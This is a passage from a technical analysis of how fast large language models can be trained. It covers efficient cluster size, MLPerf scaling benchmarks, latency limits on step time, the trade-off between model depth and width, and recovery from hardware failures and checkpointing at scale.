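shortest efficient step = 12 × L × d′² × b′ / C

The shortest efficient step time doesn't depend on the model's width or the batch size, because increasing either adds arithmetic but also lets the step be divided among proportionally more chips. For 100 layers on H100 nodes, that time is about 0.125 seconds at peak speed. The illustrative run would take at least 36 days with 4 million tokens per batch (25 million steps), or about 6 days with 25 million tokens per batch (4 million steps). At 40% of peak speed, the same clusters would need about 90 and 14 days.

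#### Faster links and sparser models

Doubling the speed of the links between nodes quadruples the largest efficient cluster, because the side d′ halves and the formula divides by its square. Larger units of hardware also allow a larger cluster. Treating a GB300 rack as one unit, with chips 2.5 times faster than the H100 and links twice as fast, gives a d′ of about 33,000. If b′ stays at 591, a batch of 4 million tokens can keep about 26,000 racks busy, or 1.9 million GPUs. This is nearly six times the H100 figure, mainly because each unit contains 72 GPUs instead of eight.

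Each node in an H100 SuperPOD can receive data 4.5 times as fast as a node in an ordinary H100 cluster, because NVLink also connects the nodes to each other. This reduces d′ to 5,900 and lets the developer divide the matrices into about 20 times as many blocks. Each copy of the model is then spread over so many chips that its weights fit in the small, very fast memory on the processors. Ordinary memory no longer limits the calculation, and b′ drops from 591 to 16. Bandwidth alone would then allow more than 200 million GPUs, but latency limits the number to about 4 million.

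The largest efficient cluster depends on the number of active parameters, P / E, so it is the same for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion active parameters as for a dense model with 1.7 trillion in total. However, the number of tokens per expert limits E. At 4 million tokens per batch, the dense model has room for 34 copies, while a model with E = 34 has room for only one. If E is any higher, each expert receives too few tokens at a time to keep its chip busy. At 25 million tokens per batch, E can reach about 210.

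Another reason the formula is optimistic for mixture-of-experts models is that it assumes each token goes to one expert. In DeepSeek-V3 each token goes to eight, and the chips must merge the results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat this case as an extension of tensor parallelism and do not model it separately. NVIDIA reports that exchanging tokens among experts directly delays the rest of the step, because it happens at every mixture-of-experts layer in both the forward and backward passes. Small delays add up until the exchange takes longer than the computation it overlaps with, and then adding GPUs no longer increases throughput.

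### The limit of 2e28 FLOP in three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined the formula with the Chinchilla ratio to estimate how large a run could be completed in three months. They also wrote a simulator that tries every way of dividing a run across a cluster and chooses the fastest. For a dense model on H100 nodes, both methods put the limit at about 2e28 FLOP. In the simulation, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at this size. The run would train a model with about 15 trillion parameters and need roughly 2.5 million H100s running at peak speed.

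The older A100 has a slightly higher limit, 3e28 FLOP. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but its memory and links have not improved as much, so it is idle more often during the same run.

The simulation also tested better hardware. The limits below are the largest three-month runs that keep utilisation above the 80% threshold.

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
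| H100 nodes with ordinary links | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| The same, with latency ten times lower | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed between all H100s | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink speed everywhere and latency ten times lower | 5e31 | 1e32 |

Faster links alone raise the dense limit 20-fold and lower latency alone raises it 5-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. For the SuperPOD, the formula gives about 3e30 FLOP, because latency becomes the limiting factor there. A larger batch matters at least as much. Replacing the researchers' cautious assumption about batch growth with DeepSeek's faster one raised the limit on H100s from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP.

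The formula and the simulation give different limits for sparse models. At a fixed batch size, the formula's limit for a sparse model is 1/E of the limit for a dense one. The researchers assume 20 training tokens for every parameter, active or not, so a sparser model trains on more text and takes more steps in the same three months. Under the formula, sparsity raises the limit only if it lets the batch grow faster than the square root of E. The simulation is based on different assumptions about how sparse models scale, and its sparse limit on the H100 is 3.5 times the dense one.

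The largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed, so the shortest efficient time grows with the square root of the run's size. A run of 1e27 FLOP is a twentieth the size of one of 2e28, so it could take about 20 days instead of 90 (90 × √(1/20)) on enough H100s at peak speed. This is consistent with the 36 days above, because the illustrative run uses three times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio and therefore takes more steps.

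All these limits are rough. The formula for the largest run contains d′ to the fourth power, so a 30% error in d′ changes the answer nearly threefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the closed-form latency results are accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. Most of their simplifications, such as ignoring hardware failures and the communication that attention needs, make the limits too high, and they expect real runs to fall below these limits.

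### Beyond the limit

A run on more chips than the largest efficient cluster is still faster, but it uses each chip less fully. Suppose data movement is the bottleneck and the developer can divide the work along three dimensions. Using eight times as many chips then halves every side of each chip's piece of the work, so each chip has a quarter as much data to move and the step takes a quarter of the time. Because the run is only four times faster on eight times as many chips, utilisation halves. In general, utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips. If the developer can divide the work along four dimensions, it is inversely proportional to the fourth root, and eight times as many chips make the run 4.8 times faster.

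If a developer already owns chips that would otherwise sit idle, poor utilisation is no reason to leave them out of a run. If the chips could be running experiments instead, adding the last of them to a run sacrifices much more research than it saves in training time. Once latency limits the speed of a step, adding chips does not shorten the run.

### How real clusters scale

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how far this theory holds in practice by timing systems of different sizes on the same training task. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters repeat each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest, but the averages for language models are still uncertain by roughly 5%.

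The most relevant test uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. MLCommons (2026) describes the test as a small slice of a full training run. It starts from an already trained model, because otherwise about half of the test would be spent in the early phase of training, when the router spreads tokens unevenly among the experts. Training then continues until loss on held-out text falls to 3.6. Each step must use at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens (63 million tokens), the largest batch in DeepSeek's own training.

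The table gives the published times in minutes. The June 2026 times are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026). The November times are from a comparison in IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese technology site's article about Google's Ironwood chip.

| Chips | GB200, June | GB300, June | GB300, November | Ironwood, November |
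|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 | 33.4 | 32.0 | |
| 512 | 27.6 | 17.5 | | |
| 1,024 | | | 8.03 | |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | | 5.03 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 or 4.83 | 3.09 | | 2.62 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | | 1.70 |
| 10,240 | | | 1.38 | |

The June figures are in minutes, though the German site Hardwareluxx prints them as seconds. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), CoreWeave gives 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes for the three largest GB300 systems. Hardwareluxx also lists 4.834 for 4,096 GB200 chips where Wccftech lists 4.384, so one of them has probably swapped two digits.

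Going from 512 to 8,192 GB200 chips cut the training time from 27.6 to 3.34 minutes. Training was 8.3 times faster with 16 times as many chips, about half of perfect scaling. Most of the loss came above 2,048 chips, since that size still reached 88% of perfect scaling. On GB300 chips, going from 2,048 to 8,192 made training 2.7 times faster, or 68% of perfect scaling, which CoreWeave calls near-linear. These three results come from one company. The results for 512 chips and fewer come from other submitters, whose software may differ, so comparisons across the whole column are less reliable.

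In November, NVIDIA's largest GB300 system, with 10,240 chips, took 1.38 minutes. That was 5.8 times faster than 1,024 GB300 chips, or 58% of perfect scaling. The new Vera Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes with 1,024 chips, about half the GB300's time, and kept more than 97% of perfect scaling from 256 to 1,024 chips, according to NVIDIA (2026). However, GB300 systems also lose very little at 1,024 chips. Google reports 96% for Ironwood from 2,048 to 4,096 chips, but only 77% from 4,096 to 8,192.

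In theory, the largest efficient cluster should grow with the size of the model and the batch, and the June results agree. With eight times as many GB300 chips, DeepSeek-V3 trained 6 times faster (from 256 to 2,048 chips), but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B trained only 2.7 times faster (from 64 to 512). Some of Llama's shortfall may come from larger batches that needed more text to reach the target.

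The formula and the benchmark runs match less well on where the losses begin. At NVIDIA's record speed for this model, 1.65e15 FLOP per second per chip on 256 GB300 chips, one step of the benchmark would take 33 seconds. The June run on 256 chips lasted 33.4 minutes, so it had at most about 60 steps. If the run on 8,192 chips also had about 60, each step lasted about 2 seconds. By the formula, H100 nodes should stay busy with steps as short as 0.125 seconds, yet the 8,192 chips lost a third to a half of their efficiency with steps about 16 times longer.

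Part of the gap comes from the model, because DeepSeek-V3's matrices are much smaller than the 26,400 on a side that the formula assumes, and its tokens visit eight experts per layer. With 8,192 chips, the batch also contains fewer than two sequences per chip, which leaves little to divide. The rest comes from effects that the formula leaves out, such as uneven pipeline groups and slow machines. CoreWeave points out that a small share of underperforming machines can stall a cluster of this size. Better engineering can recover some of the loss. Between June and November, the largest GB300 result improved by 46% with 25% more chips.

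### Why benchmark times do not scale up to a whole run

Scaling up a benchmark time in proportion to a real run's length does not give a valid estimate, even if the model is the same. Sixty steps of 63 million tokens are less than 4 billion tokens, about 1/26,000 of the illustrative run's text. The loss also falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the time to reach one loss is a poor guide to the time to reach a lower one.

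Changing the training settings can affect a benchmark time more than changing the hardware does. In a division of MLPerf that allows such changes, the computer maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack. The first attempt took 475 minutes. On the same rack, cutting the number of warm-up steps, in which the learning rate rises from zero, reduced this to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch reduced it to 50 minutes. Because these runs take so few steps, the settings that reach the benchmark's target soonest would not necessarily produce the best model after millions of steps.

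The benchmark is more useful for comparing how much arithmetic each chip does per step. In the benchmark run on 8,192 chips, each chip does about 1.7e15 FLOP per step. In the illustrative run, with 100,000 chips and 25 million tokens per batch, each does 2.6e15, about as much as in a benchmark run on 5,500 chips. The GB300 systems had lost perhaps a third of their efficiency by 5,500 chips, so the illustrative run's 40% utilisation would be hard to reach at this batch size. The comparison is crude and probably too pessimistic, because the illustrative model has 46 times as many active parameters, and its larger matrices are easier to divide among chips.

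At 4 million tokens per batch, each chip would have 0.4e15 FLOP of work per step. Each chip would have the same amount in a benchmark run on 34,000 chips, more than three times as many as in the largest run anyone has submitted. At 100 million tokens, each chip would have 1e16 FLOP, as in a benchmark run on about 1,400 chips, which is near the size at which NVIDIA's systems still scale almost perfectly. A larger batch can therefore shorten a run on a fixed cluster by keeping the chips busier, even when the number of steps is not the limit, as long as the gain in utilisation exceeds the extra text the run needs.

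## The shortest possible step

Spreading a step over more chips shrinks each chip's share of the arithmetic and the data, but it does not shorten the wait before a multiplication starts or a message arrives. With unlimited chips, these waits would make up the whole step, so its length would be the number of waits that must happen one after another times the length of each.

### Counting the waits

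Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model each layer as two weight matrices. Token vectors pass through both on the way forward, and the gradients for the layer's input pass through both on the way back. The two multiplications for the weights' gradients can wait, so each layer contains four multiplications in strict sequence. If many chips share each matrix, every one of the four involves at least one exchange, and so at least one wait:

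shortest step = 4 × layers × latency

With 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the shortest step is 3.6 milliseconds.

About half of the 9 microseconds is the overhead of launching a program on the chip, and the rest is an allowance for communication between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured the overhead by timing smaller and smaller matrix multiplications on an A100, using NVIDIA's standard software, until the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds. They estimate that a single message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, takes about 1 microsecond, and that an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one server takes about 10.

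A step of 3.6 milliseconds would leave most of the chips' capacity unused, because the whole batch has to go through the layers together. To keep a pipeline of 100 layers busy, the developer needs about 200 microbatches, and each chip does six multiplications per microbatch. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, that takes 10.8 milliseconds, three times as long.

### The illustrative run

The latency-limited time of a run is its number of steps times the shortest step. For the illustrative run this gives:

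| Tokens per batch | Steps | Latency-limited time | Arithmetic per step on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 25 million | 25 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 25 million | 4 million | 4 hours | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 hour | 10 seconds |

At 25 million tokens per batch, the arithmetic takes about 700 times as long as the waits, so latency has almost no effect on how soon this run could finish on this cluster. Finishing the arithmetic in 4 hours would take roughly 70 million accelerators at 40% utilisation, and the cluster has 100,000. Each of the 400 waits in a step would have to last about 6 milliseconds for them to add up to 2.5 seconds.

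### The latency wall

Latency matters more for much larger runs. A larger model needs more text, and unless the batch grows as fast as the text, it also needs more steps. If the run has to finish in a fixed time, each step must be shorter, and at some size it would have to be shorter than the waits. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, it is

parameters ≤ time × batch size / (80 × layers × latency)

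where 80 is 20 tokens times four waits. For three months, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, Epoch AI gets about 400 trillion parameters, or 2e31 FLOP. That is 20,000 times the compute of the illustrative run. A developer could train a bigger model on less text, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because it would get less capability from the same compute.

The formula can also give the least time for a run of a given size. A run of C FLOP with r tokens per active parameter uses √(rC/6) tokens, so

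least time = (4 × layers × latency / batch size) × √(rC/6)

If batch size and depth grow in proportion to each other, the part in brackets stays the same and the minimum training time grows with the square root of compute. With 100 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and the Chinchilla ratio, the minimum is 14 hours at 1e27 FLOP, 6 days at 1e29 and 60 days at 1e31. The illustrative run needs 25 hours instead of 14 because it uses about three times as much text per parameter.

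Batch size and depth probably don't grow in exact proportion. If depth grows as parameters to the power 0.27, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found in past models, then it grows as compute to the power 0.135. Under Epoch AI's cautious assumption about batch size, the shortest possible training time then grows as compute to the power 0.47, close to a square root. With the batch growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, the exponent is 0.40, and with DeepSeek's it is 0.31. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if batch size grows at about DeepSeek's rate, the latency wall moves from 2e31 to around 3e36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer be the binding limit.

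### Latency on recent hardware

Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware speed, according to Epoch AI. Recent measurements vary widely, depending mostly on the software and on whether the chips share a server or rack. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) times exchanges inside a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) compares links inside and between servers, and *NCCLbpf* (2026) and *Dion3* (2026) include timings of NVIDIA's standard software. All the figures are for small messages.

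| Chips | Operation | Microseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB200, standard ring method | All-reduce | 11.0 | Shen and colleagues |
| 4 GB200, new software | All-reduce | 2.4 | Shen and colleagues |
| 8 B300 in one server | Collective exchange | about 32 | *NCCLbpf* |
| 4 H100 linked by NVLink | All-to-all | about 25 | *Dion3* |
| B200, same server | Single transfer | 2.0 to 4.2 | *Demystifying NVSHMEM* |
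| B200, different servers | Single transfer | 16 to 20 | *Demystifying NVSHMEM* |
| B200, different servers | All-reduce | 32 to 60 | *Demystifying NVSHMEM* |

Shen and colleagues also estimated that the smallest possible all-reduce takes at least 1.4 microseconds on the hardware: 0.3 to read data from a chip's cache, 0.8 to write it to another chip and 0.3 to read it from the cache there. Existing software takes longer partly because chips send a separate signal that the data is ready, which takes more than a microsecond each time. Packing the signal with the data brought the time to within 7% of the minimum for two GPUs and to about 70% above it, or roughly 2.4 microseconds, for 64 GPUs.

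The delay in launching a program on the chip seems to have changed little. *Dalek* (2025) gives about 5 microseconds for an RTX 4090, a newer consumer GPU, compared with the 4.5 measured on the A100. Adding 2.4 microseconds for the exchange gives about 7 microseconds inside a rack, slightly less than the assumed 9. A program that did the multiplication and the exchange without stopping could avoid most of the launch delay, and NVIDIA's communication library has recently begun to allow this.

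Between servers, the same sum comes to about 37 to 65 microseconds. The shortest step would then take 15 to 26 milliseconds, and the illustrative run with 25 million tokens per batch would take 16 to 29 hours instead of 4.

The slower figures apply because a single rack cannot finish a step that quickly. Each illustrative accelerator processes about 100 tokens per second, so a rack of 72 needs 0.57 seconds for one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Finishing it in 3.6 milliseconds would take about 160 racks, and their chips would have to split the sequence and exchange data between racks in every layer to compute attention.

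Epoch AI's analysis of whether training runs can keep growing until 2030 uses a stricter count of eight multiplications per layer, four in each direction, because it includes those in attention. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the model's design lets attention's multiplications run alongside the others, as some published designs do. With 13.7 microseconds per multiplication inside a server, Epoch AI gets 110 microseconds per layer, and with 50 microseconds between servers it gets 400. The illustrative run's shortest step would then be 11 or 40 milliseconds. At 25 million tokens per batch the run would take 12 or 44 hours, and at 4 million it would take 3 or 12 days. Even 12 days is only about a tenth of the 116 days that the cluster needs for the arithmetic.

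### Shallower and wider models

A model with half as many layers has half as many waits, so a developer could shorten the step by making the model shallower and wider. But larger models have usually been deeper as well as wider. The curve that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the models in the Chinchilla experiments gives 96 layers for a model of GPT-3's size, the number GPT-3 has, and about 180 for 1.7 trillion parameters. The illustrative run's 100 layers are therefore already few for its size. With 180, the shortest step would be about 6.4 milliseconds.

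Nobody has shown that this pattern is best. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory cannot justify the common practice of increasing depth and width in a fixed ratio.

The most useful evidence on how much worse shallower models perform is a formula that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted to about 200 results from the Chinchilla experiments. In the formula, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to width to the power 0.98 ± 0.08, and a separate part is inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. Each part therefore roughly halves when its dimension doubles. Liu and colleagues suggest that depth has this effect because most layers make similar small corrections to the token vectors, so extra layers mainly average out errors.

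If both powers are exactly 1, the best shape for a given number of parameters has a width part twice as large as the depth part, say 2 units and 1 unit, because the number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. Halving the number of layers raises the depth part to 2 units, so the width part must fall to 1 unit to keep the total at 3. The model must then be twice as wide, which doubles the parameters and the arithmetic. With a third of the layers, the depth part alone is 3 units, so no width can bring the total back to 3. On the illustrative cluster, halving the depth would cut the limit from 4 hours to 2 but add 116 days of arithmetic.

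This estimate is rough because it assumes that the deeper model had the best shape and applies a fit from much smaller models to one with 1.7 trillion parameters. If today's models are too deep, removing a few layers would do little or no harm.

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that GPT-3 and other well-known models have 3.6 to 4.9 times as many layers as they should. They trained 30 models of up to about 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, while a narrower one with 64 layers did worse, at 2.417.

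Fahim and Karim's data do not support that conclusion well. The conclusion relies on a rule that the useful depth is 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, and the rule fails for their own larger models. The rule gives 20 layers at the width of their best 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32, and 19 at the width of their best 3-billion-parameter model, which has 40. They also estimate that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12. Starting from the 32-layer model, and assuming it trained on the 140 billion tokens they give as their maximum, this estimate implies about 140 layers for the illustrative run, while the logarithm rule implies 26. They also used the same learning rate for every model shape, which may have put the deepest models at a disadvantage.

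There is also some evidence from finished models. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers of trained models with only a small loss of quality. Leaving those layers out from the start might also work, but these experiments don't test that, because the models were trained at full depth.

### Faster links and on-chip memory

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think latency could fall at most about tenfold, to 0.9 microseconds, with anything like current technology. The shortest step would then be 0.36 milliseconds, and the illustrative run would take 24 minutes at 25 million tokens per batch.

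A large cluster probably could not reach that figure between racks. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond, and a modern Ethernet switch takes about half a microsecond to forward a packet, according to Epoch AI. A message that crosses 100 metres of fibre and one switch therefore takes about 1 microsecond, and big clusters have several layers of switches.

Larger groups of tightly linked chips keep more of the traffic off these slow paths. With the usual tree-shaped network, Epoch AI estimates that an all-reduce takes 5 microseconds longer in each direction every time the number of groups doubles. For 16 groups, this accounts for 40 of the 50 microseconds. Using four larger groups instead would save 20 microseconds. If all the servers were connected directly, the delay would not grow with the number of groups, but the wiring would be much more complex. Meta says that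 its own version of NVIDIA's communication library, which it wrote to train Llama 3.1, also saves tens of microseconds per exchange.

Holding the weights in on-chip memory also avoids the delay of fetching them from a chip's ordinary memory. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 0.9 microseconds is only several times as long as one access to ordinary memory, so a multiplication that has to fetch its weights from there can't get much faster. The chips working on each copy of the model need enough on-chip memory for both the weights and their gradients, which for the illustrative model would take about 7,000 H100 servers, or 56,000 GPUs, per copy.

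Wafer-scale chips are a more direct way to get the same benefit. Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, so data can move between its cores without leaving the silicon. The version it introduced in 2024 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The illustrative model's weights take up 3.4 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so they would fill about 77 of these wafers, or 155 with the gradients. Messages between wafers would still use external links, so a model small enough to fit on a few wafers would gain much more.

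### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the forward and backward passes but not the all-reduce of the gradients. Epoch AI estimates that, on a tree-shaped network, the all-reduce would take about 0.14 milliseconds across the 12,500 eight-GPU servers in a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 4% of the 3.6-millisecond step. This delay grows slowly with cluster size and would be about 0.23 milliseconds with 70 million chips.

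The optimizer adds sequential work. For AdamW this is very little, but Muon needs a series of matrix multiplications after the gradients arrive. The layers can do this in parallel, so the time doesn't grow with depth. Assuming 15 multiplications in the series, at 9 microseconds each they would add 0.14 milliseconds. SOAP would probably add more, at least in NVIDIA's large-batch version, which recalculates its rotations at every step instead of about every ten steps.

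Optimizers like these also exchange parts of matrices between chips. In the *Dion3* tests, even the smallest all-to-all exchange took about 25 microseconds, of which the host computer spent 15 to 17 issuing the command. Combining many small exchanges into one large one avoids repeating this delay.

Mixture-of-experts models also need at least four exchanges of tokens per layer (out to the experts and back, in both the forward and backward passes), or 400 per step. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* gives 16 to 20 microseconds for a transfer between B200 servers, so these exchanges would add 6 to 8 milliseconds to each step, more than the 3.6 milliseconds in the basic formula. DeepSeek's open-source software for these exchanges also first sends each chip the number of tokens to expect, which adds another wait.

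Finally, the formula uses one latency for every exchange, but at each exchange the step has to wait for the slowest message. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips run at a constant speed and never fail.

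## Hardware failures and recovery

In ordinary synchronous training, one chip failure can stop the whole run, because the all-reduce cannot finish without the failed chip's results and no copy of the model can start the next step until it does. In a large cluster, some hardware is usually down. If each of the 12,500 eight-chip servers in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are working at once only 0.0004% of the time.

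Before a run can recover from a failure, someone or something has to detect it. A crash usually leaves an error message, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such failures take about a minute to notice and another 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A hang, in which the job stops without any message, can take much longer to detect, because standard communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it gives up. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, failed network cards made Reflection's training job for Beam hang instead of crash, because a bug in NVIDIA's communication library kept the error from reaching the training program.

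The system then replaces the machine, rebuilds the connections between chips and loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Finally, the cluster repeats the training steps it had done since saving that copy.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports restart times at Meta. Finding replacement hardware took up to five minutes if the job gave up all its GPUs and asked for a new set. Connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program had to load data and compile code again. Even after a lot of engineering work, restarting the largest cluster took up to 10 minutes.

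### How often training stops

The usual starting point for failure rates is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B. In 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times, 47 of them planned and 419 unexpected. The 54 days amount to 21 million GPU-hours, or about 50,000 per unexpected interruption. At that rate, a single GPU would run for nearly six years between unexpected interruptions.

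Over the 54 days, Meta had an unexpected stop every 3.1 hours on average, and about 78% of these stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Wan and colleagues, among others, say that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that number comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 stops, including planned maintenance. Meta's table also gives faulty GPUs as 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, though its count of 148 out of 419 is 35%.

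Interruption rates varied across later runs. The table counts unexpected interruptions, and its last column shows the share of calendar time spent training. Google's figures come from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that model family.

| Run | Chips | One interruption about every | Effective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 14 hours | up to 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
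| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | several an hour | 93% |
| Meta, largest cluster | about 98,000 | 18 minutes | 44% with full restarts |

Cluster size explains only some of the differences. Beam reached only 77% with 6,144 GPUs. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each developer defines useful time slightly differently. *FailBench* (2026) notes that nobody had published a side-by-side test of the main recovery methods on one cluster.

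Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure is 18 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the network, which must span several buildings at that size. New hardware also tends to fail more at first. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's adoption of AMD's MI350X chip, reports that the training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed faults that appeared only at scale. For the illustrative cluster, Llama 3's rate gives a failure every 30 minutes, which is between the later figures of 18 and 50 minutes.

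### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, and rare ones leave more work to repeat. Let C be the time a save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a share C/T of the run. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so the cluster has to repeat T/2 of work every M, and

share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average of half an interval holds whatever statistical pattern the failures follow. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and the sum is smallest where the two are equal:

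T = √(2 × C × M)

Young published this formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time. With a failure every 30 minutes and a save that takes 10 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 10 × 1,800), or about 190 seconds. Saving and repeated work then each take 5.3% of the time, or 10.5% together. Five-minute restarts would take another 300/1,800, or 17%. The illustrative run would lose about 27% of its calendar time and take nearly 160 days instead of 116.

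The exact checkpoint interval matters little. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) derives a version of the formula that includes recovery time and gives 215 seconds here. Doubling the interval from the best value of 190 seconds to 380 raises the loss from 10.5% to only 13.2%.

Faster saves help much more. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) points out that a save adds no time if it overlaps completely with the computation, and ByteDance has come close to this. Its system copies the weights and the optimizer's averages to ordinary computer memory, and to a second machine, when the network would otherwise be idle. On 16,384 GPUs, a standard save stopped training for 13 seconds, while ByteDance's stopped it for 0.02 seconds. Saving at every step slowed training by less than 1%. Lamy-Poirier (2021), in *Layered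 gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*, had already calculated that fast disks could save a large model's weights after every batch, so a failure would lose one batch of work. With saves this fast, nearly all the time still lost to failures is spent restarting.

### Why whole-cluster restarts stop working

The number of failures in a run depends on its chip-hours. The illustrative run uses 278 million, so at Llama 3's failure rate it would have about 5,500 failures. A million chips would finish the run in 12 days with the same number of failures, but one would occur every 3 minutes instead of every 30. On a fixed cluster the failure rate is constant, so a shorter run has fewer failures. If lower-precision arithmetic cut the run to 58 days, it would have about 2,750 failures and lose the same percentage of its time to them.

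A full restart stops every chip, so adding chips does not reduce the time lost per failure. At five minutes each, 5,500 restarts take 19 days on a cluster of any size. On a very large cluster, a second failure also often arrives before the restart has finished, and the restart has to begin again. If failures arrive at random and saves take no time, a restart of length R stretches the run to

failure-free time × e^(R/M)

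The table applies this to the illustrative run, assuming that the chips keep their 40% utilisation at every size.

| Chips | Failure every | No failures | 10-minute restarts | 5-minute restarts | 30-second pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 116 days | 161 days | 136 days | 118 days |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 39 days | 103 days | 63 days | 41 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 12 days | 310 days | 60 days | 14 days |

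In this model the run is shortest when the time between failures equals the restart time. With 10-minute restarts, the minimum is 103 days, at about 300,000 chips. A million chips would take almost twice as long as 100,000. Real clusters would do worse, since Meta's restarts got slower as the cluster grew. The last column shows why developers have worked on keeping most of the chips training through a failure.

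### Recovering part of the cluster

The simplest improvement is to keep spare machines ready. ByteDance holds four in reserve for a job on 1,024 machines, which should be enough on 99% of days. In its tests, activating them was up to 11 times faster than rescheduling the whole job. If one machine in a group that shares a pipeline seems broken, ByteDance's system removes the whole group (eight machines in one job) and tests them later, instead of first searching for the exact fault.

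Google builds spare chips into its TPU clusters. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes optical switches that can connect any blocks of 64 chips into one machine. A group of 9,216 Ironwood chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and have 16 spare blocks. When a block fails, the switches connect a spare in its place.

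A run can also continue without the failed chips. During the training of Gemini 2.5, the system dropped the affected group of chips and continued on the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacements would have taken 10 minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the group came back. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. Reconfiguration took about half of the remaining time, and rare failures of the method took the other half. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats for debugging, so the run made new progress for about 89% of the calendar time.

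Meta's version, which Salpekar and colleagues tested on 98,000 H100s, divides the cluster into 12 copies of the model with 8,192 GPUs each. If a GPU fails, its copy drops out and the other 11 continue. Letting the copy back in is harder, because the weights it loads from the others are out of date by the time it has them. The returning copy therefore loads the weights from the end of the previous step while the others compute the current one, then contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce. Every copy receives the same sum and applies the same update, so all 12 are identical again without the others having to stop.

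Meta estimates that this raises effective time from 44% to 80%. In every 18 minutes, the whole cluster stops for 3, runs with 11 copies for 7 and runs with all 12 for 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but the answer is correct. The three-minute figure is more doubtful. In the test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a copy failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, and Meta seems to have subtracted 90 seconds of delays that it had since fixed but not retested. The measured stops give about 71%. The 44% is also too high, because it leaves out repeated work. Meta saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which is longer than the average time between failures.

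Dropping copies changes the batch size from step to step, which might harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, repeatedly removing up to three copies for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated more, but the finished models were about as good as the one trained without failures. Meta could not repeat the comparison at full scale.

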